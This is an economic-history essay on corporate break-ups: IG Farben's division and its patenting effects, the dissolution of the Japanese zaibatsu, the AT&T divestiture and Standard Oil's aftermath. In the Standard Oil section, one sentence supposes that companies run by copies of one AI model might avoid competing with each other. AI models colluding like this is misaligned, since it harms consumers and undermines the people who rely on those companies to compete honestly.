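IG Farben, formed in 1925 when several chemical firms merged, was the largest company in Germany. By the Second World War it made much of the country's synthetic fuel and rubber. It used forced labor from concentration camps and built a plant at Auschwitz, and one of its subsidiaries supplied the poison gas that the SS used there. The Allies confiscated its property in 1945, and each occupying power ran the plants in its own zone.

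*Competition and Innovation* (Poege, 2022) describes how the occupying powers' plans for IG Farben then diverged. The Soviet Union dismantled some plants in the east and turned others into state enterprises. American officials at first wanted to split the western business into small units, but each Western power became protective of the plants it was running. A proposal to put the synthetic fiber factories into a separate company failed mainly because the British government backed Bayer, which stood to lose one of them. In 1950 a frustrated American critic called the original break-up "largely theoretical".

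In 1951 the Allies announced the final structure, which had three main successor companies and about a dozen smaller businesses. The main successors were BASF in the French zone, Bayer in the British and Hoechst in the American. Every IG Farben shareholder received shares in the successor companies, much as Standard Oil's shareholders had in 1911. The successors divided the patents mainly by where the inventions had been made, and each could use the others' existing patents free of charge.

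The break-up of IG Farben is unusually helpful to economists studying the effects of dividing a company. Governments normally divide a company because of how its industry is performing, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the division from whatever prompted it. The Allies divided IG Farben because of its role in the war, and largely along the borders of their occupation zones.

Poege used German patents from 1925 to 1961, sorted into 135 classes of chemical technology. For each class he calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that sums the squares of the companies' percentage shares. The index is 10,000 when one company has the whole field and 1,000 when ten companies have equal shares. He assigned IG Farben's pre-war patents to its successor companies, mostly by the location of the inventors, and calculated the index with IG Farben whole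 and with it divided. The division lowered the index for textile coloring from 3,323 to 944. In drug development, where IG Farben had a smaller presence, the index fell only from 253 to 107.

Poege found that patenting grew faster after 1952 in fields like coloring, as it should have if more competition leads to more invention. Until then, patenting had followed similar trends in the more affected and less affected fields. His estimate implies that a field where the index fell by 200 points had about 77 percent more patenting afterwards than one where it did not fall, or roughly 36 extra patents a year. Most of the gain came from German companies with no connection to IG Farben. The successor companies also patented more, and he thinks other firms learned from their research.

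Some of the early increase probably came from a change in filing habits. The number of patents jumped immediately in 1952, while their average quality fell for a few years. But Poege also weighted patents by influence, giving more weight to those that resembled later patents more than earlier ones. By that measure the increase was gradual, as one would expect from new research.

A harder problem is that IG Farben may have invested most in the fields with the best prospects, which might have grown anyway. He therefore reran the comparison using only how the company's research was spread across the occupation zones, and patenting still rose more in the fields that the zones had divided most. Controlling for bombing, dismantled factories and the loss of eastern Germany also changed the result little. But the breakup was one event in a country that was rebuilding its whole economy, so the direction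 of the effect is more believable than its size, and the 77 percent figure shouldn't be applied to other industries.

IG Farben was also easier to divide than most companies. It had at least 25 research laboratories, and its main factories made many of the same basic chemicals, so each large successor started with its own scientists and a full range of products. Economists have found more patenting after the 1984 telephone break-up too, although that break-up mostly separated different lines of business.

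### The zaibatsu

Japan's zaibatsu were business groups controlled by wealthy families. *Effects of the Deconcentration Measures in Japan* describes a structure much like the American utility pyramids, in which a family owned a top holding company that controlled two further tiers of operating companies. The American-led occupation considered the groups part of Japan's capacity to make war and an obstacle to democracy.

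The orders came from the headquarters of General Douglas MacArthur, the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP). On November 6, 1945, SCAP (1945) approved a Japanese government plan to dissolve the holding companies of the four biggest groups, Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda. *The Holding Company Liquidation Commission Ordinance* (Government of Japan, 1946) created a commission to take over their property, and that November SCAP (1946) issued an order on transferring the families' own holdings. According to FindLaw's *Zaibatsu and “Keiretsu”*, 1,200 companies and 56 family members in all had to hand over assets, and the shares then went on sale to the public.

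The sale in Japan was a more thorough remedy than the exchange of shares at Standard Oil or IG Farben, which left the same people owning all the successor companies at first. Poege suspects that this shared ownership discouraged IG Farben's successors from competing as hard as they could have. In Japan the old owners lost their shares, and a heavy wealth tax took much of what the families had left.

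Even so, the occupiers depended on Japanese officials to carry out the work. Ericson argues that the liquidation commission did much to shape the break-ups and soften their effects, rather than simply following orders from MacArthur's headquarters. He relies heavily on the memoirs of Noda Iwajiro, a central figure on the commission, who may have had reason to exaggerate its independence.

The second stage was supposed to divide the large operating companies. Under a law of December 1947, the commission marked 325 of them as possible "excessive concentrations". But officials in Washington now wanted Japan to become an industrial ally against communism and to stop depending on American aid. In 1948 they sent an American review board to Tokyo, which stopped most of the planned reorganizations.

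Sebald (1949), in *The Acting Political Adviser in Japan (Sebald) to the Secretary of State*, reported that by August 1949 the authorities had released 297 of the 325 companies. Eleven had received final orders and six had received proposed ones, some of which required only the sale of shares or other assets. The other 11 cases were still open. Sebald expected 13 reorganizations in total, counting ten electricity companies as one case. Only the Oji Paper company had completed its division, and its successor companies still shared a building.

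Sebald also found the board inconsistent. It released Mitsubishi Electric but judged Hitachi, a smaller competitor, to be an excessive concentration. His count slightly understates the program's reach, because a few companies, including Kobe Steel, split voluntarily after their release. It also leaves out the dissolution of the family holding companies, which was far more complete.

The most important omission was the banks. Officials had considered marking at least five of the biggest for reorganization, but in July 1948 the occupation announced that this was no longer necessary. The review board also disliked orders that would have kept banks from buying shares in the former zaibatsu companies. In the 1950s many of those companies regrouped around their old banks and bought shares in each other, forming groups that became known as keiretsu. Mitsubishi's trading company, which the occupiers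 had split into more than a hundred firms in 1947, reunited in 1954. But the families did not regain control, and Japan did not allow pure holding companies again until 1997.

### Who could stop the work

*The Sling's How the “Grandpa of the VC Industry” Sabotaged the Rule of (Antitrust)*, an advocacy article, blames General William Draper for weakening the programs in both Germany and Japan. Draper, a former investment banker, had run economic policy in the American zone of Germany before becoming under secretary of the army. He certainly had influence, but he probably wasn't the only cause. The British protected Bayer for their own reasons, and the Cold War gave every Western government a motive to restart factories.

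Occupation gave the Allies more power over these companies than any American prosecutor has had. They could seize a company without proving a case against it or winning a vote in the country where it operated. But they could also abandon their original plan as easily as they had adopted it, because no one in Germany or Japan could hold them to it.

The 1935 act was much slower to start because it had to pass Congress and then survive years of lawsuits. It made dividing the utility groups the SEC's legal duty, and the work continued through a world war and a change of president. Congress eventually lost interest too, but it did not begin to loosen the act until 1978, long after the SEC had broken up the old groups.

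## The Bell telephone monopoly, 1913 to 1984

The American telephone monopoly was a single network, unlike the utility groups that the SEC divided, which were collections of local monopolies, often in distant states. By the end of 1983, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its subsidiaries had $150 billion of assets, almost a million employees and 87 million customer lines (Gilroy, *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture*, 1984). General Motors, Ford, General Electric, IBM, Xerox and Coca-Cola had fewer assets combined (*Breaking the Connection*, American Heritage, 1985).

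People called the group the Bell System, after the inventor Alexander Graham Bell. Its 22 local companies ran the wires to homes and offices and connected calls within each area. AT&T's Long Lines department carried calls between states, Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Laboratories did the research. On January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up the local companies, which held about three-quarters of its assets.

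### Why the government accepted a monopoly

Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent telephone companies appeared, many in rural areas that Bell had neglected. By 1907 they had nearly 3 million telephones, compared with Bell's 3.1 million. Prices fell, but a town might have two or three systems that did not connect, so a shop had to subscribe to all of them to reach every customer. Bell made the problem worse by refusing to let the independents use its long-distance lines. It also secretly bought some independents and pressed banks not to lend to others.

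Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, thought competition in telephones was wasteful and that one company should serve everyone. Unlike earlier Bell executives, he was willing to accept public regulation in return. He kept buying independent telephone companies, and in 1910 AT&T acquired 30 percent of Western Union, the telegraph company. In January 1913 the attorney general, George Wickersham, warned that some of AT&T's planned purchases seemed to violate the Sherman Act.

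AT&T answered in December 1913 with a letter from a vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, to the next attorney general. In the Kingsbury Commitment, the company promised to sell its Western Union shares, to buy no more independents without a federal regulator's approval, and to let the independents' customers make long-distance calls over its lines. American Heritage presents this as a large compromise for Vail. It was also a good bargain, since AT&T kept its local companies, long-distance lines and factories. At the end of 1973 the local companies still served 82 percent of the nation's telephones, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* in the antitrust case that eventually broke up the system.

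The government tried public ownership during the First World War, when it took over the telephone companies and had the Post Office run them for about a year. The Post Office raised local and long-distance rates but still lost $13 million, and in 1919 Congress called for the companies to be returned to private owners. For the next half-century the United States relied on a private monopoly with government-controlled prices. State commissions set the rates for calls within their states, and from 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated interstate service.

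Regulation gave many people a stake in the monopoly. Long-distance callers, businesses and cities paid more than it cost to serve them, and the extra money held down prices for local calls, households and rural areas, as the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* explains. But a newcomer that served only the overcharged customers could undercut Bell even with higher costs. AT&T therefore argued that cheap local service depended on keeping such competitors out.

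### The 1949 suit and the decree of 1956

Western Electric was also hard to regulate because the local companies bought most of their equipment from it, and a regulated company can usually recover its costs from its customers. If Western Electric charged too much, telephone users would pay and the profit would stay within the Bell System. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued under the Sherman Act, asking a federal court in New Jersey to take Western Electric away from AT&T and split it into three companies.

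History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*, whose title should say Western Electric, describes the suit as largely the personal project of one official, Holmes Baldridge, who had worked on a federal investigation of the telephone industry in the 1930s. The evidence on prices was open to dispute, because California's regulators had just found that Western Electric charged 45 percent less than the average independent manufacturer.

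AT&T worked to end the case through the Defense Department. *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (Greene, 1983) bases its account on the findings of a House subcommittee. In February 1952, during the Korean War, the president of Bell Laboratories asked the secretary of defense to help get the suit suspended until the war ended. The attorney general refused. The Eisenhower administration, which took office in 1953, was more receptive. That June, the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, met AT&T's general counsel at a judicial conference in West Virginia. By the counsel's account, Brownell said that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case" and suggested that AT&T could easily find some practices to give up without really hurting its business. The only record of the conversation is a memorandum that AT&T's lawyer wrote eight months later, but the eventual settlement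 fits it closely.

Soon after that meeting, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sent Brownell a letter warning that AT&T's loss of Western Electric would disrupt critical defense projects. AT&T, the defendant in the case, had drafted the letter. Wilson may well have believed it, because the Defense Department did depend on the company, which built missiles and managed the Sandia weapons laboratory.

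The FCC also helped AT&T. When the Justice Department asked for its advice in 1955, a staff lawyer named Bernard Strassburg drafted a reply describing the commission's powers over rates. In two further paragraphs, he wrote that the commission did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would have made them, and hinted that it lacked the resources to regulate the company properly. The commissioners removed both paragraphs before sending the reply.

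On January 24, 1956, after a brief hearing, the New Jersey court approved a consent decree that left the Bell System intact. The decree confined AT&T to regulated communications and Western Electric to making equipment for the Bell System and the government. AT&T also had to license its patents to anyone who paid a reasonable royalty. The ban on other businesses kept AT&T out of computers, but its managers did not consider this much of a loss at the time.

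The House subcommittee published its findings in 1959, and the criticism damaged the Antitrust Division's reputation. Many of the division's lawyers wanted another chance at AT&T.

### Competitors at the edges of the network

For decades AT&T had barred customers from using any telephone attachment it had not supplied. It applied the rule even to the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. The FCC sided with AT&T, but a federal appeals court ruled against the company, reasoning that a caller could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the telephone.

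The FCC changed course in its Carterfone decision of 1968, which let customers attach any equipment that did not harm the network. AT&T then required a protective device between a competitor's equipment and the line, which only the local Bell company could supply. Some experts, including a National Academy of Sciences panel, agreed that the network needed this protection. But the government's evidence at the later trial indicated that Bell supplied the devices late, charged too much for them and did not require them for identical equipment of its own. The FCC eventually replaced the devices with a system for registering equipment. Greene noted that AT&T could not prove at trial that the network had suffered any harm.

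Large business customers had long paid more for long-distance service than it cost to provide, and this attracted competitors, as AT&T had feared. A business with heavy traffic between two cities could lease a private line for a monthly fee instead of paying by the call. Private lines brought in about $1.1 billion in 1973, and Bell collected about 90 percent of it. Some large organizations built their own private systems. In 1969 the FCC let a new company, Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI), offer private lines between St. Louis and Chicago, which gave large business customers an alternative to Bell.

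MCI still needed the local Bell companies at both ends of its lines, because they owned the wires into its customers' offices. It complained that they refused some connections and charged too much for others. In 1974 MCI proposed Execunet, a service that would let any subscriber make ordinary long-distance calls by dialing an access code. The FCC rejected it, but an appeals court overruled the commission in 1977 and later held that AT&T had to connect MCI's long-distance calls.

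AT&T tried to shut out competitors again. John deButts, who became chairman in 1972, told state regulators the next year that he meant to oppose competition and defend the monopoly. In 1975 the company promoted what became known as the "Bell bill", which would have restored the position it held before Carterfone. History of Computer Communications' *The Justice Department* reports that the bill won respectable support in Congress, but it never became law.

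MCI sued AT&T for damages in March 1974 and eventually won $1.8 billion, which was later reduced to a much smaller award. Competitors brought more than 70 private antitrust cases in all, according to *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum*, which gives the view of an AT&T vice-president in 1995. AT&T usually argued that regulators had reviewed or approved its conduct, but the courts repeatedly rejected that defense. The competitors made the old arrangement costly and uncertain and provided the government's witnesses, though none of them could have forced AT&T to break itself up.

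### The suit of November 1974

William Saxbe became attorney general in January 1974 and wanted to restore public confidence in the Justice Department after the Watergate scandal. He was eager to act when the Antitrust Division recommended a new case against AT&T. President Gerald Ford had just called for tougher antitrust enforcement. The department sued AT&T on November 20, 1974.

The central charge was much like the one against the railway in the coal valley. Every long-distance call began and ended on local wires, which no competitor could afford to duplicate. AT&T owned most of those wires and also sold long-distance service, so it gained whenever a competitor's connection was late, poor or expensive. It could also shift costs onto local customers, who had no alternative, and undercharge for services that faced competition. Its local companies could buy equipment from Western Electric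 even when another manufacturer offered something better or cheaper.

AT&T defended its treatment of long-distance competitors by arguing that they were "creamskimming". It said the FCC wanted it to charge the same rates on busy and quiet routes so that people in remote places could afford to call. A competitor could then serve only the busy routes, where costs were low, at prices AT&T could not match. The argument was serious, but Greene pointed out that the FCC had never forbidden AT&T to vary its prices by route. By the mid-1970s the commission was also clearly encouraging competition, and he thought AT&T had to follow that newer policy even though the old one suited it better.

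The government was less sure how to fix the problem. The U.S. Department of Justice asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T, and to separate "some or all" of the long-distance business from "some or all" of the local companies. It changed these requests several times before the trial.

### Judge Greene's management of the case

For more than three years the case hardly moved. The first judge, Joseph Waddy, suspended discovery in February 1975 while the two sides argued about whether his court had jurisdiction. In November 1976 he decided that it had jurisdiction over at least part of the case, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene two months later, according to the list of case papers at the Online Archive of California. In 1978 Waddy fell ill and the case passed to Harold Greene, a newly appointed judge.

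Greene made delay much harder. He ordered each side to file a series of increasingly precise statements of what it would prove and how, and he limited discovery to the issues in the latest ones. The parties then had to list every fact they agreed on. This divided the case into 82 episodes, many of them big enough to be major antitrust disputes themselves. The trial opened on January 15, 1981, stopped for six weeks of unsuccessful settlement talks, and resumed in March. The government called nearly 100 witnesses, and AT&T later called about 250.

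After the government presented its evidence, AT&T asked Greene to dismiss the suit. He refused on September 11, 1981, writing that the evidence showed that the Bell System had "violated the antitrust laws in a number of ways", although AT&T could still try to disprove it. Greene later explained that his ruling was so detailed because AT&T's own lawyers had repeatedly asked him to say how each issue stood, so that the company could aim its evidence at the points still in dispute.

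His explanation appears in *Questions and Answers with the Three Major Figures of Divestiture*, which dates from about 1989 and contains the recollections of William Baxter, Charles Brown and colleagues. Baxter was the official in charge of the government's case, and Brown had succeeded deButts as AT&T's chairman in 1979.

### Why Baxter could persist

Ronald Reagan became president five days after the trial opened, and many senior members of his administration opposed the suit. The Defense Department, under Caspar Weinberger, warned that a break-up would endanger military communications. Malcolm Baldrige, the secretary of commerce, thought Congress should decide telephone policy, and his officials wanted to keep AT&T intact so it could compete with Japan. A task force from several departments recommended that Reagan order the case dropped. AT&T submitted a Defense Department paper as evidence,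 which angered Greene. The company had succeeded with much the same approach in the 1950s.

This time the decision fell to Baxter, a former law professor who ran the Antitrust Division, because the two officials above him in the department had stood aside. Attorney General William French Smith had been a director of Pacific Telephone, a Bell company, and his deputy, Edward Schmults, came from a law firm that had worked for AT&T. Smith still supported Baxter, according to the Federal Judicial Center, because he wanted to protect his department from the rest of the cabinet. Reagan could have ended the case but did not. Brown found that nobody in the federal government except Baxter could sign an agreement "and make it stick".

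The government's resolve in 1981 therefore depended partly on two officials' past jobs. If either had kept control of the case, the cabinet would have had a senior official to lobby.

Baxter regarded the local networks as natural monopolies, meaning that one company could run each of them more cheaply than two could, and he expected them to need regulation for a long time. He thought long-distance service and equipment could become competitive, but that a company that also owned local networks would always be tempted to use its monopoly against its competitors. He therefore wanted the local networks to have different owners from the long-distance and equipment businesses.

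In April 1981 AT&T's general counsel, Howard Trienens, asked Baxter whether the two sides could settle. Baxter told him to give up all the local companies. Trienens laughed and said he wouldn't even mention it to his management. Government lawyers were meanwhile working on a conduct remedy full of rules about which parts of Bell could deal with each other. AT&T's people called the drafts Quagmires I and II, and Brown recalled that they got worse the longer anyone worked on them.

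### Why AT&T agreed

Nine months after Trienens laughed, AT&T accepted Baxter's terms. Brown described the break-up as the "least worst" choice he had. After studying Greene's questions and rulings, AT&T expected him to take away Western Electric, perhaps in several pieces. Its leaders wanted above all to keep Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. The local companies made less money and depended on the subsidy from long-distance calls, so they were easier to give up.

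Brown may have overestimated the danger. Baxter guessed that Greene would have ordered only a "ceremonial fracturing" of Western Electric and the sale of a few local companies. Greene said he did not know how he would have ruled. If Baxter was right, AT&T gave up much more of its business by settling than it would have lost in court, although it kept the parts it valued most. It also avoided a finding of guilt. The settlement stated that it was neither an admission nor evidence against the company, which was probably valuable because so many private suits were under way.

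AT&T had hoped for years that Congress would rescue it, and in October 1981 the Senate passed a telecommunications bill that raised those hopes. But Tim Wirth, who chaired the House subcommittee on telecommunications, strongly opposed the bill and introduced a stricter one. AT&T's chairman, Charles Brown, thought every proposal got worse as Congress worked on it. Even a victory in court might have brought little relief, because AT&T's competitors could have kept fighting it in Congress, at the FCC and in their own lawsuits.

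The settlement also lifted the ban on AT&T entering other businesses, which was part of the 1956 decree that had let the company avoid a break-up. Telephone networks and computers were becoming harder to tell apart, but the ban kept AT&T from selling computing equipment or services. Brown said it caused trouble even in deciding what Bell Laboratories should develop. Baxter was just as anxious to end the ban, but he treated its removal as a concession in exchange for the break-up.

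Once AT&T accepted the main point, the two sides had little left to negotiate. When the remaining details caused trouble, Baxter went on vacation to show that he was in no hurry, and the two sides finished by telephone within a few days. They announced the settlement on January 8, 1982, less than two weeks before AT&T expected to finish presenting its evidence. Most newspapers called it a victory for AT&T, which had kept its most profitable businesses and gotten rid of the old decree.

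### Greene's review

AT&T and the Justice Department tried to avoid a full review of their settlement by Greene. Under the Tunney Act, a judge must invite public comment on an antitrust settlement and decide whether it is in the public interest. The two sides filed theirs in New Jersey as a mere change to the 1956 decree, and a judge there approved it three days later. Greene wrote that their reasoning could "most charitably be described as disingenuous". The New Jersey court transferred the old case to him, and he began a public review that drew more than 600 comments.

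Greene compared the proposed break-up with the alternatives. Separating Western Electric would have left AT&T in control of both the local wires and the long-distance business that competed for access to them. A conduct remedy would have needed constant supervision, and two former heads of the FCC bureau that regulated AT&T had testified that the commission could not control the company. Evidence also suggested that whenever AT&T had to stop one practice, it moved on to another. A court would have had to build a large regulatory staff, and Greene saw no reason to expect the court to do better than the FCC.

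He also had a political reason. He thought it "antithetical to our political and economic system" for one company to control such an important industry. AT&T's managers had mostly been careful not to abuse their position, but he saw no guarantee that future managers would be.

Greene approved a revised version on August 24, 1982. The Supreme Court affirmed it in 1983, with Justice William Rehnquist and two colleagues dissenting.

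### What the decree required

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) gave AT&T six months to submit a plan and 18 months to carry it out. AT&T first had to give the local companies enough equipment, staff and technical information to work independently. It then had to separate their accounts from its own and end their contracts for its services and for purchases from Western Electric. Finally, it had to distribute their shares to its own shareholders, much as Standard Oil's parent had done in 1911. The judgment barred AT&T from buying the companies back.

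The decree did not set the number of regional companies, and AT&T's plan grouped the 22 local companies into seven: Ameritech, Bell Atlantic, BellSouth, NYNEX, Pacific Telesis, Southwestern Bell and U.S. West. Their territories varied greatly in area, but Gilroy's figures show that the companies were similar in size as businesses.

| | Bell System, 1983 | New AT&T, 1984 estimate | Each regional company, 1984 estimate |
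|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $150 billion | $34.3 billion | $15.1 to $20.8 billion |
| Revenue | $69.4 billion | $56.5 billion | $7.1 to $9.8 billion |
| Employees | Almost 1 million | 373,000 | 74,700 to 99,100 |

The separated companies' combined revenues were far higher than the Bell System's had been, mostly because the companies now paid each other for connections and equipment.

The plan also set the limits of local service by dividing Bell territory into areas that were usually much larger than a city. A regional company carried calls within each area, and AT&T, MCI and other carriers competed for calls between areas. Larger areas let the regional companies keep more of the monopoly, but smaller ones would have forced MCI to build connections in more places. Baxter later said he was not at all sure he had got the balance right. In the late 1980s, calls within the areas still accounted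 for 24 percent of toll revenue.

The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier access equal in type, quality and price to AT&T's. They had to start offering equal access by September 1, 1984, extend it to a third of their lines a year later, and cover the rest by September 1, 1986. The decree allowed some exceptions for older switching equipment and small exchanges. Each carrier would pay a published access charge, which replaced the private division of revenue between AT&T and its local companies.

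The proposed settlement limited the regional companies almost entirely to local service and access to it. They could not offer long-distance service between the areas, sell information services or make equipment. Entering those businesses would have given them the same reasons the old Bell System had to treat competitors badly.

Greene relaxed some of these limits. He let the regional companies sell, but not make, telephones and other customer equipment, and he gave them the profitable Yellow Pages directories. He reasoned that neither business gave them much chance to harm competitors, and that the profits could hold down local rates. The companies could also enter any other market if they showed no substantial possibility of using their monopoly to impede competition there. He barred AT&T from electronic publishing for seven years. He also limited the debt each local company would start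 with, so that AT&T could not leave them too weak to survive.

Baxter thought these changes spoiled the plan because they led the regional companies to see the limits as negotiable and to keep asking for exceptions instead of helping outsiders use their networks. He also complained that the country ended up with two regulators, Greene and the FCC. Greene replied that the companies would have filed the same requests under any version of the settlement, and that the settlement required him to hear them. The early behavior of the regional companies supports Greene. Some began fighting the restrictions almost as soon as AT&T signed, arguing that AT&T had not negotiated on their behalf, a claim Baxter called "ludicrous".

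To enforce the decree, Justice Department officials could inspect the companies' records and question their employees. Each regional company had to tell its senior managers about their duties under the decree, and each manager had to sign a certificate acknowledging that a violation could lead to dismissal, a fine or prison.

### Two years of separation

AT&T filed its plan in December 1982, and Greene approved it, with changes, in August 1983. The company divided staff, buildings and equipment across the country in time for January 1, 1984, a little under two years after the settlement. Baxter had wanted AT&T's managers to do this work because he thought they would do it much better than a court. Brown accepted the settlement partly because he wanted to reorganize the world's largest company himself rather than let lawyers do it. Because AT&T carried out the break-up itself, the process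 depended unusually heavily on the company's cooperation.

The regional companies jointly owned Bell Communications Research, a research and advisory organization with an expected staff of about 8,000. It also served as the single point of contact that the decree required them to have for national security and emergencies. This requirement partly met the Defense Department's old concern about dividing the network.

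The managers of the regional companies acted against AT&T, their former parent, almost at once, in one case before the separation was complete. Greene had expected them to stay loyal, because witnesses had compared the Bell System to the Marine Corps. The Justice Department had originally wanted strict limits on the regional companies, but new officials soon wanted many of those limits removed. Greene called the reversal "quite shocking". By then the local companies had new owners and their own boards, so a change of policy in Washington could loosen the rules but could not easily restore the Bell System.

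### The IBM case

On the day he settled with AT&T, Baxter also dropped the government's other major monopoly case, against IBM. The Justice Department had sued IBM in January 1969, accusing it of monopolizing the computer business. IBM had already signed a consent decree in 1956, when the government said the company controlled 90 percent of the market for tabulating machines, the punched-card equipment that came before computers. Broadcasting Telecasting, a trade magazine, reported that IBM agreed to sell machines it had only rented before and to license its patents.

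The trial began in 1975 and was still going when Baxter took office. Telex, one of the other companies that had sued IBM, had won its case and then lost on appeal, which was discouraging for the government. Baxter concluded that the department's case had no merit and ended it after 13 years, without any concession from IBM.

Baxter was applying the same law to two companies that had each dominated an industry for decades. But AT&T's competitors could not complete a call without its local wires, while IBM's could sell a customer an entire computer system without IBM's help. The difference was not absolute, since makers of disk drives and other add-on equipment did depend on IBM's designs. The cases had also reached very different stages. Greene had told AT&T that the evidence was against it, and Baxter could credibly threaten to continue. The case against IBM had run through three presidencies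 without a similar ruling. Baxter left IBM whole on January 8, 1982, and gave it a large new competitor by releasing AT&T from the 1956 ban.

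## What the Standard Oil and Bell break-ups changed

Standard Oil and AT&T both carried out their break-ups, so economists have been able to study whether customers benefited. Oil customers probably gained little in the first ten years after the break-up. Telephone customers clearly did better after 1984, but economists disagree about how much of the improvement came from dividing the company.

### The same owners everywhere

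Rockefeller owned about a quarter of the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey, so the 1911 break-up gave him about a quarter of its stake in each subsidiary. It had owned about 69 percent of Waters-Pierce, the company that Texas prosecuted, so he received about 17 percent of that company. He also kept his quarter of the New Jersey company, which had refineries of its own.

This gave the largest shareholders a reason to dislike competition between the successors. Suppose Standard of Indiana cut its prices to win customers from Standard of Ohio. Suppose also that Indiana's profit rose by $1 million, while Ohio's fell by $1.5 million because it had to cut its own prices to keep its remaining customers. Someone who owned a quarter of Indiana alone would gain $250,000. Rockefeller, who owned a quarter of both, would gain $250,000 on Indiana but lose $375,000 on Ohio, so he would prefer that Indiana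 not compete with Ohio. If Indiana took customers from Gulf or Texaco instead, he would keep the full $250,000.

The Standard Oil decree banned agreements on prices and output, but the successors hardly needed them. Each already had its own sales territory, and its managers knew that the same few shareholders had great influence over all the boards. Companies run by copies of one AI model might likewise avoid competing, even without shared owners. AT&T's shareholders also received shares in every successor in 1984, but they numbered in the millions, and no family held close to a quarter of the stock.

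Federal investigators found little competition between the Standard companies at first. In 1917, after investigating the 1915 rise in gasoline prices, the FTC reported that the companies were still selling gasoline in separate territories, and it blamed their common stockholders. A Senate committee under Robert La Follette was just as critical in 1923.

Crandall (2001) points out in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* that the decree also left ten refining companies far from each other. The successors started with different assets. Standard of California had extensive pipelines and sales facilities, Standard of Kansas had none, and South Penn Oil produced crude but had no pipelines to move it. In the Rocky Mountain region, Standard companies still accounted for 95 percent of refined output in 1920.

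Serious rivalry among the successor companies seems to have developed during the 1920s. Those that had refineries but little crude, or crude but no customers, had to build or buy what they lacked, which took some into each other's territories. Ownership also gradually dispersed as the old shareholders sold or gave away their shares.

### Why Rockefeller got richer

ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911* concludes that breaking up Standard Oil made its owners richer and did little for competition. Theodore Roosevelt joked afterwards that Wall Street was praying, "Oh Merciful Providence, give us another dissolution." According to the Cato Institute, Rockefeller was worth about $300 million when the Supreme Court ruled against him and more than $900 million by the end of 1913. The campaigner Ralph Nader wrote in *‘Trustbusting’ Helps Consumers* that Standard's shareholders gained 47 percent in the year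 after the break-up, compared with 7.6 percent for the Dow Jones average, though he gave no source.

Economists have used share prices to test that conclusion. Share prices reflect expected profits, so if investors think a break-up will end a monopoly, the company's shares should fall relative to the market when the news arrives. Burns (1977), in *The Competitive Effects of Trust-Busting*, applied this test to the early break-ups, using the Cowles index to represent the market. According to Crandall, Burns found that Standard's shares fell when the government sued in 1906 but more than recovered after the 1911 ruling. Burns took this to mean that investors considered the decree "benign".

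Crandall repeated the test with monthly prices and the Dow Jones average. He measured how closely Standard's shares had followed the market before the suit and used that relationship to predict their later returns. The shares did 10.9 percent worse than predicted in the month of the complaint, but the shortfall had shrunk to 5.8 percent five months later. The trial court's ruling in November 1909 cost shareholders 3.8 percent, which they recovered within five months. After the Supreme Court's decision, they lost about 4 percent by August 1911, the last month in which the old company was intact. The three events together cost them about 8 percent, a mild reaction to the monopoly's dissolution.

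*Titan Agonistes* (Reksulak and colleagues, 2004) found no statistically significant reaction to the main events of the Standard Oil case. It also tested several explanations for the tripling of Rockefeller's fortune and found none adequate. One was that investors had undervalued the old company because it published no annual reports and kept its shares off the New York Stock Exchange.

Share prices are weak evidence here in any case, because shareholders gain both when a monopoly survives and when the separate companies are better run. Standard of Indiana may be an example of better management. One of its chemists, William Burton, had developed thermal cracking, a high-temperature process that more than doubled the gasoline a refiner could get from a barrel of crude. Standard Oil's headquarters thought his plan to use it on a large scale was "foolhardy", and he got approval only after Indiana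 became independent. The other successors later copied the process, and competitors licensed it.

Even the Cato Institute tells this story, and explains it by saying that a large company can be as resistant to change as any government bureau. If so, breaking up Standard did some good, of a kind that would have raised share prices. However, the surviving financial data don't show that Rockefeller's extra $600 million came from gasoline.

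### Crandall's case against break-ups

Crandall reviewed 423 monopolization cases that the government won or settled between 1890 and 1996. Only 63 ended with a court dividing or dissolving something. In 43 of those, the defendants had been coordinating prices, and the remedy could be as simple as closing a trade association. Another 17 involved mergers. The other three, including AT&T, each involved a single company whose conduct did not center on price coordination or mergers. Courts have therefore had very little practice at dividing a company that grew as a unit.

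Crandall examined the best-known cases and concluded that only the Bell break-up was followed by a clear increase in competition. He had been a consultant to Microsoft, which was fighting a break-up order when his paper appeared in 2001. But his figures come mostly from published histories and government statistics, so other economists can check them.

For Standard Oil, his figures confirm that the company was losing ground before the government won. Between 1899 and 1911, its share of refining capacity fell from 82 to 64 percent, its share of fuel oil sales from 85 to 31 percent, and its share of gasoline sales from 85 to 66 percent. By 1920 the successors together refined 50 percent of the crude oil that American refineries used. Their share was shrinking by about 2.7 percent a year after the break-up, only slightly faster than the 2 percent before it.

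The 1920 figure adds the successors' shares together as if they were still one company. That was fair while they didn't compete with each other, but the main purpose of a break-up is to make the parts of a company compete. Once they do, their combined share no longer measures any company's power over prices.

Crandall also looked for a change in crude oil prices and output after 1911. His equations covered 1889 to 1917 and allowed for economic growth, electricity production and the new western oil fields. He found no significant effect on prices, and output was if anything slightly lower than expected. But his data end in 1917, the year the FTC reported that the successors were not competing, and the last three years include the First World War. He also had no suitable annual figures for gasoline and kerosene, the products most of Standard's customers bought. His results are good evidence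 that the break-up changed little in its first six years, but we can learn almost nothing from them about the 1920s.

Comanor and Scherer (1995) studied a longer period in *Rewriting History*. They asked what would have happened if the courts had left Standard Oil whole and divided United States Steel, which the Supreme Court refused to break up in 1920. They compared the two histories, including market shares, productivity growth and plant sizes. Such a comparison can capture benefits that took decades to appear. But the spread of cars also helped oil companies grow, and U.S. Steel lost market share for decades without any break-up, which gives some support to Crandall's view that new competitors weaken dominant companies anyway.

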